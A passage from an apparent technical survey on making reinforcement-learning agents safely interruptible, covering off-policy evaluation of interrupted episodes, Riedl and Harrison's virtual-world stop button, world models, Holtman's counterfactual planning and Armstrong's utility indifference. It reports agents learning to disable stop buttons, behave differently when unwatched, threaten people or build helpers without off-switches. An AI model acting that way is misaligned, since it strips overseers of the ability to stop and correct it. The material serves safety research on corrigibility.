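Here V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onward, which the agent has learned from other episodes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an operator stops the robot just as it reaches a state where V(s′) is 0.9. With bootstrapping, the target for its last step is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the program instead counts the stop as the end of the task, the target is 0. In that case, if the operator stops half the robots that get this far, the average target is about 0.41, and the robot learns to undervalue the places where people stop it.

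Pardo and colleagues demonstrate the mistake on a small grid. Reaching one corner earns a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner earns 20, each move adds −1, and an episode lasts at most three steps. With γ at 0.99, the cell next to the larger prize is worth 49, and the cell behind it should be worth −1 + 0.99 × 49 = 47.5. But a third of the moves from that second cell run into the time limit, and counting those as final lowers its value to 31.3. The error compounds with distance. Four cells from the larger prize, the value should be 44.6 but falls to 12.0, so an agent there would take the smaller prize if it could collect it in one move, for 19. In the experiment, the agent without bootstrapping always headed for the nearest prize, while the agent with bootstrapping went for the larger one, although no episode was long enough to reach it from far away.

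With the same correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated walkers that often reach the limit. It notes that researchers often don't document this detail.

Bootstrapping is wrong if the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues trained another hopper to travel as far as possible in a fixed time and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which makes sense in a race but not for a robot that has to keep going. Similarly, bootstrapping past an operator's stops is appropriate only if designers want the agent to plan as if the stops won't happen.

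Pardo and colleagues say that bootstrapping is valid whenever something outside the environment ends an episode early, provided the value predictions are reliable. They suggest starting episodes from widely varied states, so that some begin where others were cut off.

### The bias from deleting interrupted trips

Deleting the interrupted episodes and averaging the rest is simpler, but it can introduce the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 trips. Fifty are in dry weather and worth 1 each, and fifty are in the rain and would be worth 0.2 each if they ran to the end. The operator interrupts 80% of the rainy trips, so only ten of those finish. The average over the 60 finished trips is about 0.87, whereas the average without interruptions would be 0.6.

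| Treatment of the interrupted trips | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | (50 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 60 | 0.87 |
| Score them as zero | (50 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 100 | 0.52 |
| Count each completed rainy trip five times | (50 × 1 + 10 × 5 × 0.2) / 100 | 0.60 |

Sorting boxes indoors also earns 0.6, so the two jobs are equally good. Deleting the interrupted trips makes carrying look much better than sorting, and scoring them as zero makes carrying look worse. The weight of 5 gives the right answer because the operator let one rainy trip in five finish, so each finished rainy trip has to count as five.

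If the operator interrupts every rainy trip, no weighting can correct the estimate. The log then holds 50 complete dry trips and 50 unfinished rainy ones. It would look the same whether finishing in the rain was worth 0.2 or −10, but the true average would be 0.6 in the first case and −4.5 in the second.

Deleting cut-off trips does less harm when the designers estimate a value for each situation instead of averaging whole trips. They can estimate from the ten completed rainy trips that a rainy trip is worth 0.2, and the weather record shows that half the trips are rainy. Combining these with the value of a dry trip gives 0.6 without any weights. But this method also fails if no rainy trip finishes.

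### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy (the target policy) from data produced by another (the behaviour policy). Researchers developed it for cases where running the target policy would be expensive, risky or unethical. For an interrupted agent, the target policy is the agent acting alone, and the behaviour policy is the agent together with its operator.

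Importance sampling generalizes the weight of 5. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form. At each step, divide the probability of the recorded action under the target policy π by its probability under the behaviour policy π₀:

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Then multiply the ratios for the whole episode, multiply the result by the return G, and average over all episodes in the log:

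V = average of (ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρ_T × G)

If the operator stops the robot with probability p at some step, and the robot never stops by itself, the ratio is 1 / (1 − p) when the operator lets the robot continue and 0 when the operator stops it. In the rain, p is 0.8, so the ratio is 5 when the robot continues. A step-wise version weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, so it can also use rewards from before a stop.

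The method needs no model of the warehouse and is right on average, but it assumes that the designers know both probabilities. It also assumes common support, which means that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. An operator who always steps in violates this assumption. The designers must also choose the target policy without using the episodes they evaluate it on.

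The main drawback is high variance. Suppose the operator stops the robot with probability 1/6 at every step. Each step without a stop has a ratio of 1.2, so a trip of 50 steps has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Only about one trip in 9,100 lasts that long, so a log of 1,000 trips has about a 10% chance of containing one. If a trip earns 1 for finishing and nothing before that, the estimate is 0 when the log contains no finished trip and 9.1 when it contains one. The average estimate over many such logs is correct, but the designers have only one log.

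Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This usually reduces the variance, but it introduces a bias that disappears with more data. Jiang and Li also prove a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased method. If the designers assume nothing about how the environment works, so that every history counts as a separate situation, this limit depends on the squares of these multiplied ratios.

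Stronger assumptions allow better estimates. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight individual states by how often each policy visits them, which avoids multiplying ratios along a whole episode. Their example is a circle of states where one policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly counterclockwise. Both policies visit every state equally often, so a single ratio per step would be enough, but whole-episode weights grow exponentially. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, find that one long run can be enough if the state contains everything relevant and the environment's rules stay the same. If the rules change over time, evaluation is feasible only when the two policies are similar.

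### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation applies bootstrapping to a whole log. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, begin with an arbitrary function Q₀ and repeat two steps. First they compute a target for every recorded move from s to s′:

y = r + γQₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′))

The method then fits a new function Qₖ to these targets by ordinary regression. After K rounds, the estimated return from a starting state s is Q_K(s, π(s)). As in Safe Sarsa, each target uses the action the target policy would choose in s′, whether or not the operator allowed it. The method can also combine pieces of different trips. If one trip breaks off in the third aisle and another starts there and finishes, the method can use the second to estimate the rest of the first.

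Le and colleagues prove that the error is at most

γ^½ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × [√β (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C / (1 − γ)^½]

The last term shrinks as K grows, and C is the largest possible cost or reward per step. The quantity ε shrinks with more data, and d measures how badly the chosen type of function, such as a neural network of a given size, can fail to represent the result of one round. The factor in front is about 30 when γ is 0.9 and about 1,000 when γ is 0.99, so small errors matter more in long tasks.

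The bound depends on coverage through β, the concentration coefficient, which measures how much more often a policy could reach a situation than that situation appears in the log. If the agent could reach a situation that is missing from the log, β is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Le and colleagues mention the "combination lock", an environment where only one exact sequence of moves leads to the reward. With two options per move and 20 moves, random moves would produce the sequence about once in a million attempts, and if the log contains no success, the regression has no data on the reward.

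In tests on a simulated racing car, with about 94,000 recorded steps, fitted Q evaluation was significantly more accurate than three importance-weighting methods. On a small grid, it did about as well as the best of them. The racing data came from a trained driver with some randomness in its choices, and no operator kept it away from dangerous bends.

### The doubly robust estimator

Fitted values vary little but may be wrong in ways that the log can't reveal, while importance sampling is unbiased but erratic. The doubly robust estimator combines them. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to whole episodes, working backward from the last step:

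V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γV_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q̂ is a fitted action value, and V̂ is its average over the actions that the target policy might choose. The bracketed term is the difference between the recorded outcome and the prediction. The estimator starts with the prediction and adds a weighted correction.

Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot correctly predict 1 for dry trips but predict 0.3 for rainy ones. The predictions average 0.65. Each of the ten completed rainy trips falls short of its prediction by 0.1 and has a weight of 5, so the correction is −10 × 5 × 0.1 / 100 = −0.05, and the estimate is 0.6. If the designers instead correctly predict 0.2 for rainy trips but use a wrong weight, such as 3, every correction is zero and the estimate is again 0.6. The method gets its name because either the predictions or the weights may be wrong, as long as the other is right.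 The predictions must come from separate data or from a different part of the log.

The doubly robust estimator was more accurate than importance sampling in all four of Jiang and Li's comparisons on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The estimator still needs common support. If no rainy trip finishes, there is no shortfall to weight, and the estimate for rain is just the prediction.

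### When the log omits the reason for the stop

So far the operator has responded only to rain, which the log records. Now suppose that 25 of the 50 rainy trips would be worth 0.4 each and the other 25 would be worth nothing because of a loose load, which the operator can see but the robot's sensors miss. The operator stops all 25 worthless trips and 15 of the others. As before, 40 rainy trips stop and 10 finish, but each of those 10 is worth 0.4. Giving them a weight of 5 now produces an estimate of 0.7, although the true value is still 0.6.

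In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use episodes that break off and don't resume to estimate a policy's value as if no episode had been cut short. They prove that if the chance of a break depends only on what the log already contains, fitting values to the recorded steps gives an estimate that converges to the right answer as the amount of data grows. If the chance also depends on the unseen next state or reward, the estimate can be biased. Researchers cannot tell from the log alone which case applies, so they have to decide from what they know about the setting.

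Their remedy divides the contribution of each step still in the log by the estimated probability that the step would stay there, and they show how to add these weights to fitted Q evaluation. Estimating that probability requires a "shadow variable", which helps predict the outcome but affects the chance of a break only through the outcome. For the warehouse robot, a motor temperature that the operator never sees might qualify.

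In a simulation with 1,000 episodes, the unweighted estimate was too low by 0.61 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. The weighted estimate was off by about 0.02, and its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. Coverage for the unweighted intervals was higher with 500 episodes, at 90%, because adding data narrows the intervals without moving them toward the true value.

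Wang and colleagues also used hospital records of patients with sepsis, about 72% of whom had incomplete records, mainly because they left intensive care early. To check the method against a known answer, they took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them, making healthier patients more likely to drop out. The value of the doctors' own policy was 1.08 on the full data, 0.50 after deletion, and 0.99 after deletion with weights applied. Deletion made the treatment look worse because the healthier patients had left. The robot's missing data had the opposite effect, since the operator had removed its worst trips.

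*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) covers outcomes measured as a length of time, such as how long a customer stays. If the record stops before the customer leaves, the true time is unknown but longer than the recorded one. Suppose 80% of customers stay beyond a month, but half of the records stop before then for unrelated reasons. Counting the end of every record as a departure gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, however many records there are. Dividing by the 50% chance that a record is not cut off within a month restores the 80%.

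They tested this on a simulation built from Starbucks customer data. The correction cut the mean squared error of importance sampling from 216.7 to 11.8, although the variance rose from 3.1 to 10.5. The doubly robust version had a slightly lower error of 10.7. But when they trained policies to shorten the time before a purchase, the correction reduced the doubly robust learner's average time only from 39.1 to 38.2. A biased estimate can still rank most actions correctly. The proofs assume that, among customers with the same features and offers, the time when the record ends is unrelated to the true time before a purchase. El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a similar assumption for their agents to safely discard interrupted steps.

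### Operators remove the cases that matter most

Human operators choose when to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes robot training in which an operator may step in when the robot is unlikely to make meaningful progress. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla drivers report taking over before a manoeuvre because they felt uncomfortable or didn't trust the car. Afterwards they often couldn't tell whether they had needed to. One said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

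Designers who want to correct for such takeovers need to know how likely one is in each situation. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) estimates this probability by dividing overrides by opportunities to override at each time step, regardless of the robot's state. That may be enough to anticipate when a person will step in, but it wouldn't correct the estimate from the warehouse log. The operator stopped 40 of 100 trips, so every completed trip would get the same weight, 1/0.6, and the estimate would be 0.87, the same as if the designers had deleted the interrupted trips.

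*Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) argues that a pricing system can start learning from past data without importance weights when a person approves or overrides its proposed prices before they take effect. This is reasonable if the same approval step will continue, but the system then learns how well it performs with a person checking it, which is different from how well it would perform alone.

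Designers also cannot simply use what happened after the takeover, because a person was then in control. *Q-OIL* (2026) scores recorded actions by the time they imply for reaching the goal, where 1 is the best possible score and higher is worse. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and human interventions 3.16. In 30.1% of the intervention segments, the robot lost progress toward the goal. A person may do better than the robot would have, or worse if they take over in an awkward position, so treating the rest of the record as the robot's own could bias the estimate in either direction.

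Without records of the robot continuing alone, the estimate has to be extrapolated from other situations. *ROVE* (2026) describes a robot that wipes handwriting off a board. The robot's own attempts rarely covered states in which it had erased only some of the writing, and its critic tended to overestimate the value of those states. Adding videos of people recovering from such states lowered the critic's predictions and brought them closer to actual progress.

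The problem grows as supervision improves. Suppose an operator always stops a robot one metre from the edge of a loading dock. The log contains thousands of safe moves across the yard and no falls. A value function that fits the yard data well may also assign a high value to the last metre, and a robot trained on it may learn to head for the edge. The data would be better if the operator sometimes reacted too late. Orseau and Armstrong's rule that the stop button must sometimes fail also preserves coverage. A button that works 99% of the time lets through one dangerous trip in a hundred, and that trip is given a weight of 100. Designers might accept such failures when the risk is wet boxes, but not when it is a fall from a dock.

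These errors also affect the agent's incentives. If an accurate estimate replaces the missing rewards, the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone stops it, so it has no reason to avoid or seek a stop. But if the designers have data only from dry trips, they might credit every interrupted rainy trip with 1, when finishing it would earn 0.2. The robot then scores highest by going out in the rain and being stopped. If the estimate is too low, it scores highest by avoiding the operator.

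Designers can simulate the part of an episode that the records don't cover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo does this when a safety driver takes over. Waymo starts from the recorded movements of the car and the surrounding traffic, and simulates the next few seconds as if the driver hadn't intervened, to find out whether the car would have hit anything.

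## Finishing the episode in a simulation or a learned world model

Waymo runs its simulation after the drive is over, whereas Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed moving the learning agent into a simulation as soon as somebody stops it. The robot halts, but the agent keeps working and collecting reward in a virtual copy of its surroundings. Because the agent loses no reward when it is stopped, training gives it no reason to prevent a stop.

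### A button that reroutes the robot

Pressing Riedl and Harrison's button disconnects the agent from the real robot's sensors and motors. The agent then receives sensor data from a virtual world, and its commands move a virtual robot. Meanwhile the real robot stops, and an operator can steer it out of danger by remote control.

The virtual world has to produce data in the form the agent is used to. A robot with cameras needs realistic images of its actual workplace, which somebody first has to scan in three dimensions. For a robot with depth sensors, the program has to turn the scan into a point cloud. An action must also have much the same result in the virtual world as in the real one.

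Returning control is harder, because by then the agent's data no longer match the robot's position. The operator may have parked the robot across the yard while the agent was stacking virtual boxes. If the agent simply got its real sensors back, it would find itself far from its work and lose reward on the way there. Riedl and Harrison therefore return control in two phases:

1. The program makes a copy of the agent, and the copy drives the real robot back to work. It follows a fixed policy, without exploring or learning. The original stays in the virtual world, where it keeps earning reward and updating its table of action values.
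2. When the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever observed, the virtual world shuts down. The agent takes over the real robot with its updated table.

The program waits for the highest reward so that the switch back to the real world doesn't lower the agent's Q-values. In Q-learning, the target for the agent's last virtual move includes the value of the next state, which is now a real one. If that state were worth less than the virtual one, the loss would enter the table and could spread to earlier states. Waiting can also produce a small undeserved gain if the agent was somewhere worse in the virtual world. Riedl and Harrison argue that the agent still won't seek out the button, provided that moving carries a penalty and the button is far enough away.

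### Five cases on a small grid

Riedl and Harrison tested the idea on a grid with one work cell. The agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in that cell and loses 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walks around the grid and sometimes presses a button, which sends the agent away from the work cell in a random direction. The agent can disable the button by going to the button's cell and choosing a special action. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

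The step counts in the table follow from the points, since each step outside the work cell scores 11 points lower than a step inside it.

| Case | Points per trial | Steps outside the work cell, in the agent's data | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Interruptions start after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
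| Virtual world, two-phase return | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Virtual world, immediate return | 9,758 | 22 | No |

With an ordinary button, the detour to disable it takes two extra steps and loses the agent 22 points, while the interruptions lose it more than 4,000. An agent that finished training before the interruptions began keeps losing those points because it never learned that the detour would improve its score, whereas an agent that is still learning discovers this.

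With the virtual world and the two-phase return, the agent scores as if nobody had pressed the button. The real robot spent 263 steps per trial under remote control or on its way back to work. At 11 points a step, this leaves a deployment gap of about 2,893 points, and the robot's actual work was worth about 7,074. The owner bears this loss, which the agent's score doesn't include.

The immediate return leaves some of the loss in the agent's data. The agent in this test never learned to disable the button, although doing so would have raised its score from 9,758 to 9,945. Riedl and Harrison then moved the button by one cell and changed the reward outside the work cell from −1 to 0. With the immediate return, the agent disabled the button every time and earned 9,970 points. That total allows only three steps outside the work cell, so disabling the button apparently took no longer than going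 straight to the work cell. With the two-phase return, the agent left the button alone on the same board.

Riedl and Harrison used Q-learning, which ignores interruptions if forced moves enter the data as the agent's own. But they describe a press as a random change of state, which suggests that their program recorded the action the agent had chosen. Q-learning would then treat the press as part of the environment and learn to avoid it, which would explain why the agent learned to disable the button.

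### Matching the rewards of two worlds

The simulation must be as hard as reality. If the agent gets less reward in the simulation, it can learn to associate the stop button with a loss and avoid it. If it gets more, it can learn to get itself stopped.

The grid experiment shows roughly how close the match has to be. The agent spent about 263 steps per trial in the virtual world, and a detour to disable the button would have lost it 22 points. If the virtual work cell had given 9.9 points per step instead of 10, the agent would have lost about 26 points per trial, enough to make the detour worthwhile. An error of 1% can therefore restore the incentive when interruptions are frequent and the button is close by. The error would matter less if interruptions were rare, or if disabling the button meant giving up many more points.

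Designers can copy a grid environment exactly, but a real workplace is harder to copy because it has worn tyres, wet floors and colleagues who move things. Riedl and Harrison say the method still needs tests in visually complex worlds. They considered giving the agent extra reward for each interruption instead, but thought it would be hard to calculate the right amount and attach it to the right states. Hudson's later transformation of the reward uses this approach without a simulation, by rewarding the agent as if it could refuse to be stopped.

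### An agent that detects the switch

The agent may notice that somebody has pressed the button, as long as the press seems to have no effect. Hiding the button wouldn't help much anyway, because an agent could discover that trials last longer when it locks a certain door, without knowing that the door leads to a button. But the internal switch that reroutes the data must stay hidden. Riedl and Harrison assume that the agent can neither observe nor change this circuitry, and they say that no guarantee is possible if it can.

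An agent that could only observe the switch might still have no incentive to avoid it, because its score would be the same in both worlds. But it could learn to behave differently in each. For example, if careless stacking does no harm to virtual people, the agent may become careless around them and stay careful in the real world, much as the agents in the absent-supervisor gridworld took the short route only when the supervisor was absent. An agent that had come to value real boxes on real shelves, rather than reward, would have a motive to resist the button once it knew what the button did.

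An agent that could change the switch would be a more serious problem, since it might cut the operator's connection or move itself to a simulation that gives higher rewards.

How easily an agent could detect the switch depends on what it learns. A simple Q-learner doesn't learn which state follows which, so it wouldn't notice a sudden jump from a virtual shelf to a real one. An agent that learns to predict its next state would notice the jumps, but Riedl and Harrison expect it to treat them as noise if they are rare. A more capable agent might work out the cause. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that an agent's model of the world could come to include its own hardware, for instance after it reads its design documents online.

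Agents with a memory have a further difficulty when they regain control. Conrad and colleagues found that takeovers made facts about the flight harder to recover from their drone's memory. After the takeover, the altered memory led to different actions, which changed the flight path and therefore what entered the memory next. Their drone at least received real observations throughout, whereas an agent returning from a virtual world would remember events that never happened.

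### Imagined rollouts

Few workplaces have a ready-made simulation, so designers may want the agent to learn one, called a world model, from data. An imagined rollout is a sequence of states and rewards that the world model generates while a policy chooses the actions.

The Dreamer family of agents, which dates from 2020, trains almost entirely on rollouts of this kind. In the world model described in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, a second network predicts how those numbers will change after an action, and two more networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. To train a policy, the program starts from a recorded situation, lets the policy choose an action, predicts the result and repeats. The policy then learns from the predicted rewards.

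*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent trained on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy in rollouts generated by its world model, without playing the actual game. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes, each an hour long, and was the first agent to do so from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the players.

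Hafner and colleagues also had a person play the game inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, the simulated world stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds. That might be long enough to finish a robot's grasp after somebody has stopped it, but it is too short for the rest of the robot's work shift.

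MuZero and its successors use a learned model to plan before each action. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the three functions involved. The first turns past observations into a starting state, the second predicts the next state and reward, and the third suggests promising actions and estimates the value of a state. A tree search uses them to compare many possible continuations.

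Recent work has extended both families. The same paper represents the state as a set of separate objects, and *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses one world model to plan in many tasks. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) presents a version of Dreamer that predicts the next encoded observation without reconstructing the image. In *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026), one model proposes actions and generates pictures of their likely results, so it can revise a plan before carrying it out.

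### How errors grow with the horizon

A learned model is never exact, and its errors add up over a rollout. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which limits how far the value of a policy in the model can differ from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

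V is the true value, V̂ is the value in the model, ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, and ε_T measures the error in the predicted next state. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong states has an ε_T of 0.02.

The term 1 / (1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The effect of errors in the predicted state grows with the square of this horizon. If the rewards are exact and the model misplaces 1% of the probability, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 points at a horizon of 10, and 99 out of 100 at a horizon of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some methods keep their rollouts under about ten steps. These methods can use an estimated value for later steps, as in bootstrapping.

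Lobel and Parr show that the standard bound is too pessimistic, because it lets the model misplace more probability than there is. Their own bound can't be improved:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same model, it gives about 0.8 points at the shorter horizon and 50 at the longer one. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice these amounts.

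In the example that reaches this limit, the agent actually stays in a state where it earns 1 point per step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no points and no exit. An error of a given size therefore does the most damage when the model wrongly predicts that something might interrupt the agent.

### Policies that exploit the model

These bounds apply to any policy, but training favours policies with high predicted returns, and some of those predictions are high because of mistakes in the model. Researchers call this model exploitation.

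*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) gives a clear example, in which a humanoid robot had to pick up a box. In one rollout in the learned model, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and an invisible force pulled the box toward it. The researchers ran the faulty policies on the real robot, where they failed, and used the recordings to correct the model. *RENEW* (2026) describes how to repair such models with preferences instead.

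Nobody can collect such recordings in places where operators always stop the robot, such as the edge of the loading dock. If the model wrongly predicts a reward for driving off the dock, and the program finishes each interrupted episode in the model, the agent receives that false reward every time operators stop it there. This gives the agent an incentive to be stopped at the edge.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that designers can't avoid the problem entirely. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. Apart from trivial cases, every model that doesn't rank all policies correctly reverses the order of at least one pair, even among policies that are close to optimal, so limiting training to good policies doesn't remove the risk.

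But small reversals may not matter, and the paper also gives a horizon within which large ones can't occur. If the designers accept reversals of up to 1 point and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Dreamer 4 uses a γ of 0.997, an effective horizon of about 333 steps, and the same guarantee would require an error below 0.001%. Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft shows that imagined training can work far outside the guaranteed range. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and a safety argument may need to do the same.

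### World models that learn the interruptions

A world model learns to reproduce the episodes it was trained on. If operators cut some of those short, some of its imagined episodes will end early too, and making the model more accurate won't fix this. An imagined episode is idealized only if the designers remove the interruptions.

The return that Dreamer 4 learns from shows where they get in:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

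Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is an estimated value, and λ sets the weight of the estimate relative to the rest of the rollout. The flag cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has ended, and a 0 removes all later reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same device in its sample code. *DreamTest* (2026), which uses a world model to look for failures in trained agents, also has the model predict when an episode will end.

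Suppose a world model learns from the log of the warehouse robot whose operator stopped it whenever it rained. The operator cut short half of the outdoor trips in the log, so about half of the outdoor trips the model simulates will also end early. A policy trained on these simulated trips learns to stay indoors, just as the robot did from its real trips, even though nobody interrupts it during this training.

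In the worst case for the simulation lemma, the model wrongly predicts a stop at 1% of steps. A model trained on a log in which operators really stopped the agent that often would make the same prediction. It would fit the log perfectly, but at a γ of 0.99 its estimate of the return from an uninterrupted episode would still be off by 50 points out of 100.

Designers can start by correcting the flag so that it is 0 only when the task itself has ended. This is not enough if the log continues after the stop, because the model will also have learned that a robot in the rain tends to stop and stay there. An imagined episode that continues with a parked robot yields no reward.

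As with Q-learning, the remedy is to record the action the robot carried out. If the log contains "stop the motors" each time the operator stopped the robot, the model learns that stopping the motors halts the robot, which is true whoever gives the command. In a rollout, the policy chooses all the actions, so the robot halts only if the policy tells it to. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the model has learned how the world responds to actions, but not the function that replaces them. If the log instead contains the action the agent proposed, the model learns that the command to drive forward often fails in the rain.

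Some interruptions bypass the robot's actions, as when somebody lifts it off the floor. Designers can leave these steps out of the model's training data, but leaving out whole trips would make the model too optimistic, for the same reason that deleting them biases an average. Hafner and colleagues used recordings of successful play to teach the policy what to imitate, but they prevented a similar bias by training the predictions of what happens next only on an unselected sample, "to avoid optimistic generations".

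MuZero's successors may be harder to correct. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes them as predicting rewards, values and promising actions, with no separate flag for the end of an episode. An interruption in the data would lower the predicted rewards and values, so designers would have to correct the training targets for both.

### Holtman's two worlds

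Holtman turned this kind of editing into a general design method called counterfactual planning. The agent builds a model of a world that deliberately differs from the real one, works out the best action there, and then takes that action in reality. In a simple example, the factual world has two ordinary dice, one green and one red, and the counterfactual world is the same except that the red die has a six on every side.

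Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what. The learning world diagram represents what really happens. The state of the environment influences the agent's action, both influence the next state, and each step goes into a record that the agent learns from. The planning world diagram represents what the agent calculates. The calculation starts from the current state, uses the predictions learned from the record, and assigns a reward to each step. The best policy in the planning world determines the agent's actions in the learning world.

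For the agent with a stop button, the learning world also contains an operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". Once it has changed to "stop", it stays there, and the agent does nothing from then on. Three events trigger the change:

- Somebody presses the button.
- The agent has run for longer than a fixed time, which protects against overseers who can no longer reach the button.
- The reward that the agent expects in its planning world exceeds a limit, which may mean that it has suddenly become much more powerful.

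The planning world has no operating mode. The agent may predict that somebody will press the button, but in its calculation the press has no effect and the agent keeps working. In the off-switch gridworld, this agent would therefore take the direct route and leave the button alone. The record contains the actions the agent actually took, including doing nothing after a stop, so the predictions don't pick up the operator's influence through the agent's actions.

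One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realize that the button could keep it from reaching its goal, and would remove the button. Holtman answers that this confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function, and nothing there can switch it off. The agent in the learning world just copies the planning agent's actions. This reply is sound for a system that actually chooses its actions this way. It would be weaker for a neural network trained to imitate such a planner, because the network could acquire its own aims.

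Holtman notes that designers could build these agents by modifying existing model-based systems. In a system like Dreamer, designers would correct the continuation flag and the record of actions. A hand-built world like Riedl and Harrison's needs no such correction, since it contains no operator unless the designers add one. Counterfactual planning also avoids the awkward return from the virtual world, because the agent uses its real sensors throughout and only its calculations leave out the stop.

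### What the missing button leaves open

The edit removes the agent's direct incentive to prevent itself from being stopped, but it can still have other reasons to control the button. Holtman gives the example of an agent rewarded for making paperclips, which might calculate that it could make more by threatening people until they help. If its model of people is accurate, it will also predict that the threats work better when nobody can reach the button. Blocking the button then raises its reward even though the button does nothing in the planning world, because people there still behave as if it worked. This incentive disappears if the agent predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first.

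The people in the planning world can also cause trouble because their controls don't work. Holtman found this in simulations of a related design, which lets people update the agent's reward function through a terminal. The planning world's inhabitants had no working terminal, so they ended up physically attacking the agent. An agent that expects such attacks may prepare for them in reality, where people could have used the terminal instead.

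The agent also has no data on what happens when it keeps working after someone presses the button, because it does nothing after a real press. The planning world depends on predicting this. If people leave the room after pressing the button, for instance, the agent has to guess what they would do if it kept working. A wrong guess could make a press look advantageous, which would give the agent a reason to provoke one.

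The agent may also damage the button by accident, through a random exploratory move or a mistake in its predictions. Holtman doesn't think any design can eliminate these risks, and recommends several independent safeguards.

The hardest case is an agent that builds other agents. It would build them to earn more reward in the planning world, where stop buttons have no effect, so it would have no reason to give them working ones. Pressing the original agent's button would then stop it but leave its helpers running. The limit on expected reward might stop the agent before it finishes the first helper, but only if it foresees how powerful it and the helper will be together. Holtman describes stopping such helpers in general as an unsolved problem.

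## Rewarding an agent as if it could refuse to be stopped

Designers wouldn't need a virtual world if they could give an agent exactly the reward it loses from each interruption, because its score would then be the same whether or not anyone stopped it. Riedl and Harrison thought this amount would be hard to calculate. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025, revised in 2026), Hudson goes further and rewards every action as if the agent could refuse to be stopped.

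### Paying for the lost future

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose makers don't fully know its motives. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the threat, so that it gains nothing by taking control of any of these.

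A utility function assigns a number to how well things turn out by the standard of an agent's goal. In one version of the proposal, the agent has two of them. U_X measures its ordinary task, and U_Y takes over when somebody presses a switch. U_Y might, for example, reward the agent for saving its work and suspending itself. The designers add a compensating term θ to U_Y:

θ = max E[U_X | a] − max E[U_Y | a]

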